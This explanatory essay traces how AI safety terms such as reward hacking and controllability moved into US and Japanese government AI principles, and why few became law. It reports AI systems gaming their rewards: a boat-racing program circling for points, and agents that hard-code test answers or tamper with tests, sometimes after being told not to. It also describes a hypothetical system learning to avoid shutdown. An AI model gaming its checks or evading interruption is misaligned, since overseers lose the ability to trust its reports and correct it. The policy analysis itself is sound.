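# How technical AI safety concepts enter government AI principles, and when those principles become law

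## Soft law, the safety ideas, and theories of how norms spread

Technical AI safety is the branch of computer science that studies how AI systems come to act in ways their makers did not intend, and what people can do about it. Since about 2015, its researchers have coined or refined terms such as *reward hacking*, *controllability*, *verification* and *loss of control*. Over the same period, companies and governments have adopted hundreds of frameworks and sets of principles for building and using AI. Some of the researchers' terms have appeared in the governments' texts, and a few have later appeared in binding law.

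Most of the government texts are *soft law*, meaning principles, guidelines, declarations and codes that set expectations without being legally binding. *Hardening* happens when such an expectation becomes legally binding, gets more precise wording, or gains a body that can enforce it. This is still the exception in AI. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes international responses as "overwhelmingly non-binding", and even the voluntary initiatives have few members. It cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred other states had joined none.

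A full account therefore has to explain both how a technical idea gets from a research paper into a government's principles and why legislators later turn only some principles into law. The two explanations may differ.

### Measuring how hard a rule is

Soft law is a loose category. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, count even insurers' conditions and laboratory procedures as soft law, so long as they steer AI towards ethically desirable goals. That is too wide for comparing one government text with another. A better instrument is the one that Abbott, Keohane and colleagues built in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). They describe how far a rule has become law along three dimensions:

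- *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds the actors it addresses, so that they have to answer for a breach in legal terms and not only in political ones.
- *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids.
- *Delegation* is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, hold to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it, and perhaps make further rules.

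Each of these is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Under this scheme, law is hard when all three are high, or at least when obligation and delegation are.

A hypothetical national statute contains the sentence "Developers of frontier models shall take reasonable steps to ensure that a person can shut a model down." (A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; some laws define it by the computing power used to train it.) The statute directs a ministry to publish guidance, sets no penalty, and rules out lawsuits.

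| Dimension | Score | Reason | What would raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High, though short of the top | The sentence is in a statute and has "shall" in it, but a duty to take steps is weaker than a duty to achieve the result | "Shall ensure that a person can shut a model down" |
| Precision | Low | "Reasonable" means something only in a particular case, and the sentence has no time limit and no test | "Within ten minutes, on every server that runs the model" |
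| Delegation | Low | The ministry can advise, but nobody can inspect, fine or sue | An agency with power to inspect developers, issue binding rules and impose fines |

The same sentence with "should" in place of "shall", in a ministers' declaration, would keep nearly all its substance and lose its obligation.

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer has the same profile as the invented statute. Abbott and colleagues class it as high in obligation but low in precision and delegation, because states accepted binding duties in general language and gave no independent body authority over them. What followed is a textbook case of hardening. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules, and a procedure for dealing with non-compliance then added some delegation, though it still fell short of a court.

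Strictly, Abbott and colleagues would call the Vienna Convention partly soft, since two of its three scores are low. Most lawyers would call it hard because it is legally binding. In the plainer usage, "soft law" means only texts that are not legally binding, and a vague or toothless statute is still a law, but one with low precision or low delegation.

These scores describe the form of a rule, not whether anybody obeys it. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out on purpose so that the scores could be used to test whether legalisation improves it. A precise rule may also be undemanding. In their example, drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual, so a "drive slowly" sign will slow them down but a speed limit of 55 will not.

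Vague wording is not always a weakness, because courts or agencies can make it precise over time. The Sherman Act, the founding American antitrust statute, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves the courts to work out what that covers. The body of precedent is now quite precise. Where no court or agency has that job, the people who interpret a vague rule are usually the ones it was meant to restrain. So a word like "robust" can mean almost nothing in a declaration and still acquire a definite meaning in a statute that a regulator enforces.

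Governments often choose soft law deliberately because it is quicker to agree on and intrudes less on sovereignty. It is also easier to revise, which helps when nobody knows how a technology will develop. Wallach and colleagues point out that states can test a commitment in soft form before they formalise it. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states first adopted without binding force. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later imposed binding obligations and spelled out ideas that the Declaration had only sketched.

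But it doesn't follow that soft law tends to harden. The level of legalisation in the whaling regime stayed roughly constant even as the regime's substance changed, and in monetary affairs it seems to have fallen when states gave up fixed exchange rates. Abbott and colleagues decline to say whether legalisation is increasing overall. A government that dislikes a binding proposal can even back a competing voluntary text.

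### What the safety researchers meant

*Reward hacking* happens when an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They had trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The reward was the game's score. People play CoastRunners to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it.

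The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The program worked as built, maximising a quantity that its designers had assumed stood for winning races. Clark and Amodei argued more generally that people often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure. They listed some remedies, including imitating human players and letting people rate the program's attempts, but added that these might also have shortcomings. Their post referred readers to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that discusses the problem at greater length. In today's vocabulary, the boat's behaviour is a small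 failure of *alignment*, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

*Controllability* is the ability of people to direct, correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. If a system learns from reward, controlling it depends on its incentives as well as on a working off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it loses the reward. The robot therefore learns that going out brings less reward than the designers intended, and it may settle on staying indoors. The operator wanted only to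 keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns accidentally retrained it. A more capable system might learn to avoid the person who can shut it down.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, roughly, it still learns the behaviour that would be best in a world without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already meets this condition. Q-learning values each action by the best action available next, even if the operator forces a different one, so interruptions do not distort its estimates. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually followed, so interruptions do bias it, but a small change to the algorithm fixes this.

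This result is much narrower than "controllability" in a policy document would suggest, because it concerns how interruptions affect learning. An operator might still notice trouble too late, or have a switch that stops only some copies of the software. Policy writers tend to have the whole range of failures in mind, including the extreme case of *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

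*Verification* has the longest history of these terms and causes the most confusion. In 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the researcher Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that grew out of an open letter on AI. They divided the technical work on making AI robust into four parts:

- Verification asks whether the system satisfies the formal properties its designers specified. In the engineers' slogan: did I build the system right?
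- Validity asks whether a system that meets its formal requirements might still behave in unwanted ways. Did I build the right system?
- Security is about stopping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control is about whether people can still govern the system once it is running. If I built it wrong, can I fix it?

Engineers usually call the paper's "validity" *validation*, which means checking that a system that meets its specification also does what people need. If the specification for the boat in the lagoon is "maximise the score", the program easily passes verification but fails validation. Security would be the issue if a rival player had tampered with the score counter, and control would be the issue if the operators wanted to stop the boat in mid-circle and retrain it. The program would satisfy a law that obliged developers only to verify their systems, in the engineers'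 sense.

Policy writers rarely use "verification" in that sense. They often mean any check by someone other than the developer, which is closer to how arms-control negotiators use the word. An outside audit may include validation, and it may include no formal proof. So when "verification" appears in government principles, one has to read the surrounding text before attributing it to computer scientists.

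### Four accounts of how norms spread

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind should behave. "Developers should be able to shut their models down" is a norm if enough governments and companies hold it, whether or not it is law. Political scientists have spent decades studying how norms spread, mostly norms about human rights, weapons and the environment. Four of their accounts lead to different expectations about AI principles.

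The best-known theory of how norms spread is the norm life cycle, from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It begins with *norm entrepreneurs*, people or organisations that try to persuade governments to adopt a new norm. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker moved by the battle of Solferino, helped found what became the Red Cross and pressed for the first Geneva Convention. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and language that names and dramatises the problem. If they win over a critical mass of states, the norm reaches a tipping point. In the *cascade* that follows, other states adopt it quickly because of peer pressure and concern for their own standing, even where nobody at home is demanding it. The last stage is *internalisation*, when people stop arguing about the norm.

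Finnemore and Sikkink take their numbers from campaigns that succeeded. The campaign for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win the support of twenty states, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against landmines had the support of sixty states by May 1997, and 124 joined the treaty that December. In both cases, support began to spread faster once about a third of the states then in existence were on board, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens sooner.

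A third of the United Nations' 193 members would be about sixty-four governments, but which governments endorse an AI norm matters more than how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. For frontier models, the critical states must be above all the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Chesterman also stresses that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. A principle endorsed by sixty-four governments could therefore change very little if none of them has a frontier developer.

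The life cycle model also includes hypotheses about which norms are likely to spread. Clear and specific norms should do better than ambiguous ones. So should norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially when the causal chain is short, and norms that campaigners can tie to one that people already accept. Loss of control fits these criteria awkwardly. It could cause bodily harm, but the chain from a training run to an injury is long, and experts dispute many of its links. Finnemore and Sikkink also admit to having no theory of why tipping happens or when to expect it, and a cascade is much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict.

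Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objects that work of this kind treats the spread of norms as foreign campaigners teaching local officials. He focuses instead on how local actors reshape a foreign norm to fit their existing beliefs and institutions, which he calls *localisation*. He takes the model from historians of early Southeast Asia, where rulers sought out Indian ideas of kingship because those ideas raised their own authority. The rulers kept their older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy and left out the Indian ideas that did not suit them. Acharya uses *grafting* for tying a new norm to an established local one, and *pruning* for cutting away the parts that do not fit.

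Acharya's modern test case is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which faced two foreign proposals in the 1990s. One was "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe that its advocates in the region had recast as "cooperative security". ASEAN adopted it as the basis for a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the rule against members interfering in one another's internal affairs, and it produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya attributes the difference to how far local actors could rework each idea to fit their existing beliefs. He adds that "insider proponents", local people whom nobody can dismiss as agents of foreigners, help this process, and that localisation is most likely where people think their existing rules are inadequate rather than wrong.

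If he is right, safety terms should change when another country adopts them, moving closer to something older in that country, such as a product-safety tradition or a doctrine of state supervision. The key person will more often be a local official or professor than a foreign researcher. An existing ministry will probably take on the new task and keep its old goals. Wholesale copying of a foreign text would count against the theory, at least in countries with strong traditions of their own.

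Haas (1992) focuses on a different mechanism, expertise, in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An *epistemic community* is a network of experts whose shared knowledge and policy aims give it influence over governments. To qualify, its members must share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy project. Haas argues that policymakers who do not understand a technical problem cannot tell where their country's interest lies, so they turn to experts. The experts frame the problem and propose policies, and may also take posts in the agencies that carry the policies out. In the clean-up of the Mediterranean, a case from Haas's other work, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and then to staff them with like-minded ecologists.

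AI looks like a promising case for Haas's theory, since few technologies leave ministers more uncertain. If the theory holds, safety ideas should appear where safety researchers sit on drafting committees, and should last where researchers go on to staff an office. But it is doubtful whether the researchers form a community in Haas's sense. Wallach and colleagues describe a split among people who study AI risk, between those concerned with present harms such as bias and those concerned with dangers as remote as human extinction. When two groups of experts disagree, a minister can choose between their framings, and that choice is political. Haas allows for something like this. In the special issue, John Ikenberry's study of the economists behind the postwar settlement found that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from political conflict.

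The approach is also biased toward studying scientists, because they are easy to find. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on the concept had focused narrowly on groups of scientists. In AI policy, lawyers, standards engineers and career civil servants may matter as much as the people who write the papers, and they have their own professional vocabularies.

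Krook and True (2012), in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*, question the life cycle model's assumption that a norm stays the same while it spreads. They treat norms as unfinished processes. People keep arguing about what a norm means after governments adopt it, and related norms, which are also changing, influence it from outside. The norm may drift in meaning, gain additions, serve purposes its creators would have disliked, or be reversed.

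Krook and True study two norms about gender equality that all 189 member states of the United Nations accepted at Beijing in 1995. One was to bring more women into decision-making, and the other, gender mainstreaming, was to weigh the effects of every public policy on women and men. Governments acted quickly, and more than a hundred countries now have quotas for women candidates or government offices for women's affairs. But the two norms, which the Beijing conference had treated as complementary, diverged and often conflicted, and their effects varied widely from country to country. Krook and True conclude that norms spread because they can mean different things to different people, and that this is also why they so rarely achieve what their creators hoped.

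This contradicts the life cycle model on a point that AI principles can help to settle. Finnemore and Sikkink report that clear and specific norms are more effective. If such norms also spread more easily, a term with a sharp technical definition, like "reward hacking", should spread widely. On Krook and True's view, it should stay in research papers while looser terms such as "robustness" and "human oversight" spread internationally, with slightly different meanings in each country. Both views could be partly right if vagueness helps a norm win signatories and precision makes it more effective afterwards. In that case, the terms that spread furthest will need the most rewriting before anyone can enforce them.

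All four accounts deal mainly with adoption rather than hardening. Finnemore and Sikkink come closest to explaining hardening. They argue that writing a norm into specific rules and organisations usually precedes a cascade, because it settles what counts as a violation, but they also note that women's suffrage spread without this step. Abbott and colleagues can measure hardening but do not try to explain it. A full explanation will have to draw on ordinary politics, such as who had a majority, which companies objected, and what had just gone wrong.

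### Grading the evidence of influence

Norms leave records because, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, people feel obliged to justify themselves when a norm is in play. The United States made a point of explaining why it had to keep landmines in South Korea, which it would hardly have done if no norm against them existed. Such a record is evidence that a norm exists, but it is weak evidence of where the norm came from. It therefore does little to establish whether an idea in a government's principles came from research published three years earlier.

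The rival explanation that is hardest to exclude is that AI safety research and government principles both took their terms from older engineering fields. Software engineers were verifying and validating programs long before anyone worked on AI safety, and "controllability" has had a mathematical definition in control theory since about 1960. A civil servant with an engineering degree could write these terms into a set of principles without having read any safety research. Given this possibility, the usual kinds of evidence rank as follows, strongest first.

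1. *Verbatim reuse.* The government text repeats a distinctive phrase or definition from the earlier one. Independent authors seldom arrive at the same twelve words. The phrase does have to be distinctive, so "human oversight" proves nothing, and both texts may have copied a third.

2. *Explicit citation.* The government text, or an official document that accompanies it, names the research. The drafters therefore knew of the work. They may still have added the reference late, to lend authority to a decision they had already taken.

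3. *Drafters' testimony.* Someone who was in the room recalls where the idea came from. Such people know things that no document records, but memory is fallible, and both researchers and officials like to have been influential. Minutes from the time are worth more than an interview years later.

4. *Shared personnel.* A researcher who worked on the idea also sat on the committee or advised the ministry. This establishes an opportunity and no more. Anyone who finds Haas persuasive will be inclined to overrate it. His own contributors asked for better evidence: they compared policymakers' beliefs and behaviour over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not.

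5. *Similarity or timing alone.* The two texts resemble each other, or one came out soon after the other. A shared engineering tradition would produce the same resemblance, and so would a scandal that set researchers and officials writing in the same month.

The ranking makes foreign influence harder to establish when norms have been localised. Local drafters who graft and prune as Acharya describes will have replaced the foreign wording, and they may have good reason not to cite a foreign source. Even where the influence was real, there will then be no verbatim reuse or explicit citation, and the only evidence will be testimony or drafts that still contain the borrowed phrase.

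## Reward hacking and the White House reports of 2016

The term *reward hacking* went from a research paper into a White House report in less than four months. Google announced the paper on 22 June 2016, and on 12 October the US government published a report that repeated the paper's description of reward hacking word for word, which is unusually strong evidence of influence. The term then got no further than research agendas, which is harder to explain.

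### A paper about practical accidents

The paper was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its subject was accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a machine learning system because of poor design. The authors picked out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

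- *Negative side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot earns its reward when it finds no messes, so it switches off its vision, covers messes with something it can't see through, or hides from people who might point out new ones.
- *Scalable oversight.* The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask somebody about every object.
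- *Safe exploration.* While trying out mopping strategies, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- *Distributional shift.* Habits that the robot learned in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking both start from a wrong objective. In reward hacking, the objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Amodei and colleagues point out that a wrong objective gives harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". They also suggest that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way; a more capable cleaning robot, for example, would be better at hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up.

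Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios invited speculation and were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems. The paper gave norm entrepreneurs names for the problems and let officials discuss AI safety without discussing human extinction.

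### Who brought the idea to government

The government was already looking for material when the paper appeared, so the paper was well timed but did not prompt the effort. On 3 May 2016 the Obama administration announced a new subcommittee on machine learning and AI. On 15 June, a week before Google's announcement, that subcommittee commissioned what became *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on networking and information technology.

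The White House's science office held a workshop on safety and control that same month. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, spoke there, and several speakers referred to the paper. This account comes from the October report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It is about as good as testimony from drafters gets, because officials wrote it down within four months and had no obvious stake in the paper's reputation.

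Another speaker, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued that extensive testing was the most effective protection available. He said developers should list the possible bad outcomes and build a test for each. Reward hacking is hard to catch this way, because the system finds a solution that nobody thought to list.

The science office also asked the public for comments in June and received 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term risks of AI, submitted its own comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts about those risks from some of the responses.

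Nick Bostrom, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, recommended four "shovel ready" research topics: scalable oversight, interruptibility, reward hacking, and value learning, which means inferring what users want without asking them directly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also used the terms "scalable oversight" and "reward hacking" for two of its problems. The idea of reward hacking was older than that paper, though, and Bostrom cited a 2011 paper on it by Ring and Orseau. His example was a system that causes problems so that it can earn rewards for solving them.

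Alex Kozak, responding for X, Google's former experimental laboratory, endorsed the paper. He called the five problems "the right technical challenges for innovators to keep in mind" and repeated the example of a robot covering up messes. The endorsement was not fully independent, because X and Google had the same parent company.

Other respondents thought that people were exaggerating the danger of AI:

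- Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". In his view, fears of rogue AI rested on the mistaken belief that machines can become sentient.
- Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, asked officials not to use alarming terms for a risk that nobody could quantify. Doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".
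- Stephen Smith, for AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. He did not want "false perceptions of threat" to curtail research.

In these extracts, no respondent attacks the idea of reward hacking itself. The Chamber comes closest, but its argument fails on the paper's example of a robot that covers up a mess. The robot does operate within the parameters that people gave it, and it needs no will of its own to do so. Hagemann and Smith were objecting to superintelligence, which Amodei and colleagues had been careful not to rely on. Smith also wanted public money for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and he suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people need to keep control. Industry was also divided. Boeing's respondent, Manuel Beltran, wrote that general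 AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

### What the October report did with it

The National Science and Technology Council named the paper in its section on safety and control and quoted all five problems, including the robot example. The passage on reward hacking is identical to the paper's. The only real difference is in the last problem, where the robot moves from an office to a factory floor in the revised version of the paper, but in the government's text habits from factory floors may be "outright dangerous in an office". Google's June announcement also has the robot moving from factory to office, so the officials probably copied an early version of the paper.

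Straight after the quotation, the officials added a gloss. They wrote that a system might be superhuman at detecting dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an outlet, so the overall problem was how to give machines common sense. That explanation fits the mop example well enough but fits reward hacking badly, because the fault there is in the reward. A robot with excellent common sense about spills would still cover them up to collect its reward. In Acharya's terms, the officials grafted a new idea onto a familiar one, the clever machine that does something silly, and pruned the part about incentives.

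The Council expected general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, to be at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about such a system "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term are almost the same whether or not those concerns are justified. In both cases, the government should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

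That argument holds only if the two sets of policies coincide. A government that took the fears seriously might want the power to stop a training run, which it does not need to protect privacy. Still, MIRI called the report "very promising", largely because of its commitment to research. Safety researchers had gained recognition and a case for funding, but sceptics had kept the researchers' fears out of regulation.

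None of the report's 23 recommendations mentions reward hacking. The closest is Recommendation 19, under which AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies should work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". This could have come from AAAI, which had asked for such a field, or from the workshop, where it was a common theme. The recommendation scores close to zero on obligation, precision and delegation.

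### A different name in the research plan

The companion plan calls the same problem "goal misspecification," which NITRD listed among four challenges for AI safety. It explained that human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goals may differ from the ones the programmer intended. Goal misspecification is the designer's mistake, whereas reward hacking is the system's exploitation of that mistake. A designer can misspecify a goal without consequence if the system never finds the loophole.

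The footnote to that list credits a Defense Department presentation on autonomy from March 2015, fifteen months before the paper came out. So the idea also reached the White House through military engineering, and the plan would probably have included something like it without the paper by Amodei and colleagues. The plan does cite their paper, but in a footnote to the next sentence, as the first of several works on AI safety in general. A reader who checked only for a citation would mistake the paper for the source of the concept.

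The plan went further than the report on long-term risks. Under the heading of long-term safety and "value-alignment", NITRD considered AI systems that rewrite their own software. It called for research into ways to confine such systems during evaluation, infer users' values, and build value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification". The government was apparently willing to fund research on these risks, but did not want them to drive policy.

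The first Trump administration revised the plan in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), which kept the original text on safety and added new passages around it. The Biden White House revised it again in the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).

| Document | Name for the problem | Wording | Listed alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
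| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Reward hacking | How to ensure that the robot "won't game its reward function" | The paper's four other problems |
| NITRD, October 2016 | Goal misspecification | Programmed goals "may not match the goals that were intended" | Complex environments, emergent behaviour, human-machine interaction |
| *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan*, 2019 | Goal misspecification | Unchanged | Unchanged |
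| White House, 2023 | Specification gaming | The system meets numerical requirements "but somehow avoids accomplishing the desired task" | Existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and AI's deep entanglement in daily life |

The 2019 edition kept the citation of the paper and the whole section on value alignment. This shows only that nobody objected to them enough to cut them, since text can stay in a new edition without anyone deciding to keep it.

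NITRD says the 2023 edition includes relevant text from the earlier plans, but the safety strategy no longer contains the list of four challenges or the section on value alignment. "Specification gaming", a term that safety researchers had popularised in the meantime, appears in a paragraph on long-term risks that are "difficult to quantify currently". In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had taken care to separate the problem from speculation about superintelligence. The White House put the two side by side in 2023, although the boat-racing program had already shown the behaviour in 2016.

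### Why it stayed in research agendas

One reason is that these documents are research and development plans, which set out what agencies should fund. All three editions present the problem as a subject for study, and none contains a sentence about what developers should do about it, so legislatures had no norm of conduct to turn into law.

The term also kept changing, which cannot have helped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, used "reward gaming". *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) traces the later history, from the catalogue of "specification gaming" that Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020 to the first formal definition of reward hacking, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022. The definition compares the proxy, which is the reward the designers measure, with the true reward, which is what they actually want.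 The proxy is unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The score in the boat-racing game fails this test because circling the lagoon raises the score but loses the race.

This definition is precise, and Finnemore and Sikkink would expect precision to help. However, applying it requires a written statement of the true reward. This is given in a theorem, but designers rarely have one, and without it an inspector visiting a company would have nothing to compare the proxy with.

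Perhaps reward hacking looked too small a problem to regulate in 2016. That was a fair view then, but it is hard to hold now. MIRI's September 2026 review, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* by Joseph Rogero, finds that AI agents often cheat. They write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code or tamper with the tests, sometimes after instructions not to. In one study that Rogero cites, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale for the exploit.

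MIRI has an interest in the subject, but independent experiments support the same conclusion. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 gridworlds into text-based tasks for language models. Each model could see one reward, while the researchers also scored it on a hidden safety objective. Without training on the tasks, both frontier and mid-sized models earned high visible rewards but did worse on the hidden objective. Training them on the visible reward widened the gap, because they settled into locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. Gridworlds are toy problems, so these results are evidence of a tendency but give little indication of how often it causes trouble in ordinary use.

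A better explanation for the lack of rules is that no developer can promise a system free of reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and a new objective "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation". Nearly every developer would break a law that allowed only objectives without loopholes. Repairs can go wrong too, since each one adds another objective. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for having too much influence over its surroundings, and noted that the agent might then smash a vase so that it no longer had the option of breaking it later.

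Official and semi-official texts of 2026 still treat reward hacking as something to study or watch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, is another research agenda. It is organised around the older engineering vocabulary of specification, validation and verification, and a wrongly specified reward would belong under specification. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents does use the term reward hacking. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) concerns an experiment in which AI agents working on alignment research discovered ways to hack their reward. The entry classes this as an "AI Hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. This classification is weak evidence of a step towards regulation, because the OECD labels the text as AI-generated and no committee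 of governments deliberated over it.

If a rule does come, it will more likely be a duty to test and report than a duty to prevent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends making reward hacking an "audit target" whenever developers train a model against an imperfect reward. The survey separates four mechanisms that the one term now covers: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting the visible tests, manipulating the environment in which the program runs, and neglecting any aspect of quality that nobody measures. It also sets out what a credible report of reward hacking should contain:

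- the unit of analysis;
- whether the model had a chance to inspect the tests or the scoring code;
- how many independent runs the testers made;
- how they decided what counted as an exploit;
- whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

The survey's example shows why such details matter. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey treats this only as suggestive evidence about a single model family and does not infer a general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates across models. A regulator could still require developers to publish such figures in a standard form, and could check them without defining what the developer intended.

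## Controllability and verification in Japan's guidelines

In April 2016 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications, proposed eight principles for AI research to the other G7 governments. One was "controllability", meaning that humans should be able to control AI systems. The proposal came two months before the research paper from which the White House took the term "reward hacking". The ministry's experts expanded the list to nine principles in July 2017. Japan's current guidelines for business still include the word "controllability", but only in one bullet point, and the country's 2025 AI law does not require any developer to act on it.

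### The ministry's experts

The ministry convened three groups in turn. Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, describes the first, which began meeting in early 2015, as twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, with no lawyers. The second had forty-seven members, a few of them lawyers. It met from February to June 2016, and the principles went to the G7 during that time. The third, the Conference toward AI Network Society, started in October 2016 with thirty-four members and four advisers, and wrote the draft guidelines.

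The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, a later, undated membership list for the third group, gives an idea of who was in it. Osamu Sudoh, a professor at Chuo University, chaired it. The other members included executives from NTT Data, NEC, Fujitsu, IBM Japan and Microsoft Japan, law professors, the machine learning researcher Masashi Sugiyama, and representatives of a housewives' federation and a study group on technology for older people. This group was less like-minded than the network of experts Haas had in mind.

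The conference was about AI systems that communicate over networks. Its goal was a "Wisdom Network Society", in which people live in harmony with such systems and share data and knowledge freely and safely. The worry was that one system's faults could spread far through a network, even across borders.

### From eight principles to nine

The minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented the eight principles to the G7's information and communications ministers at Takamatsu. They were transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The handout, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, gave each principle one line. The line for controllability was "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The handout proposed only that governments start discussing an international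 guideline, not that they adopt the principles. By the ministry's own account, the other governments agreed to hold that discussion.

Nothing in the handout points to AI safety research. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had made control one of their four topics in 2015, so the experts could have taken the idea from them, but the only evidence for that is similarity and timing, which is the weakest grade of evidence. An engineering origin seems more likely, because the commentary on the 2017 guidelines, as Kozuka reports it, uses the language of people who build robots and cars. In it, "intrinsic safety" means reducing hazards such as the kinetic energy of actuators (the parts that move a machine), and "functional safety" means adding devices such as automatic brakes.

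The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explained the new ninth principle, collaboration, in a paper on its public consultation, *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017). The principle was that developers should make their systems able to connect and work with others. Ministry staff wanted it in order to stress the benefits of AI networks. Hitoshi Mitomo, the vice-chair, had warned that too much emphasis on risk would make an unhappy impression.

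Staff sorted six of the other principles by the kind of risk they addressed. Transparency and controllability addressed risks specific to AI, security and safety addressed engineering risks, and privacy and ethics addressed legal and social risks. One draft order put transparency and controllability first for that reason, but the final text put collaboration first.

The wording also got weaker. In 2016 the aim was "ensuring" controllability. By July 2017, the principle was that developers "should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" (quoted in Yoshinaga, 2025, *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*). The wording of the transparency principle changed in the same way.

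Members' comments in the consultation paper suggest why. Toshiya Jitsuzumi wanted a restrained text because nobody could foresee how AI would develop, and another member, Itakura, wanted academic freedom to be prominent. Toshio Iwamoto of NTT Data, by contrast, expected that once AI networks became part of society's infrastructure, systems would have to meet a certain standard to connect to them. If that standard were made law, it would amount to a licensing requirement.

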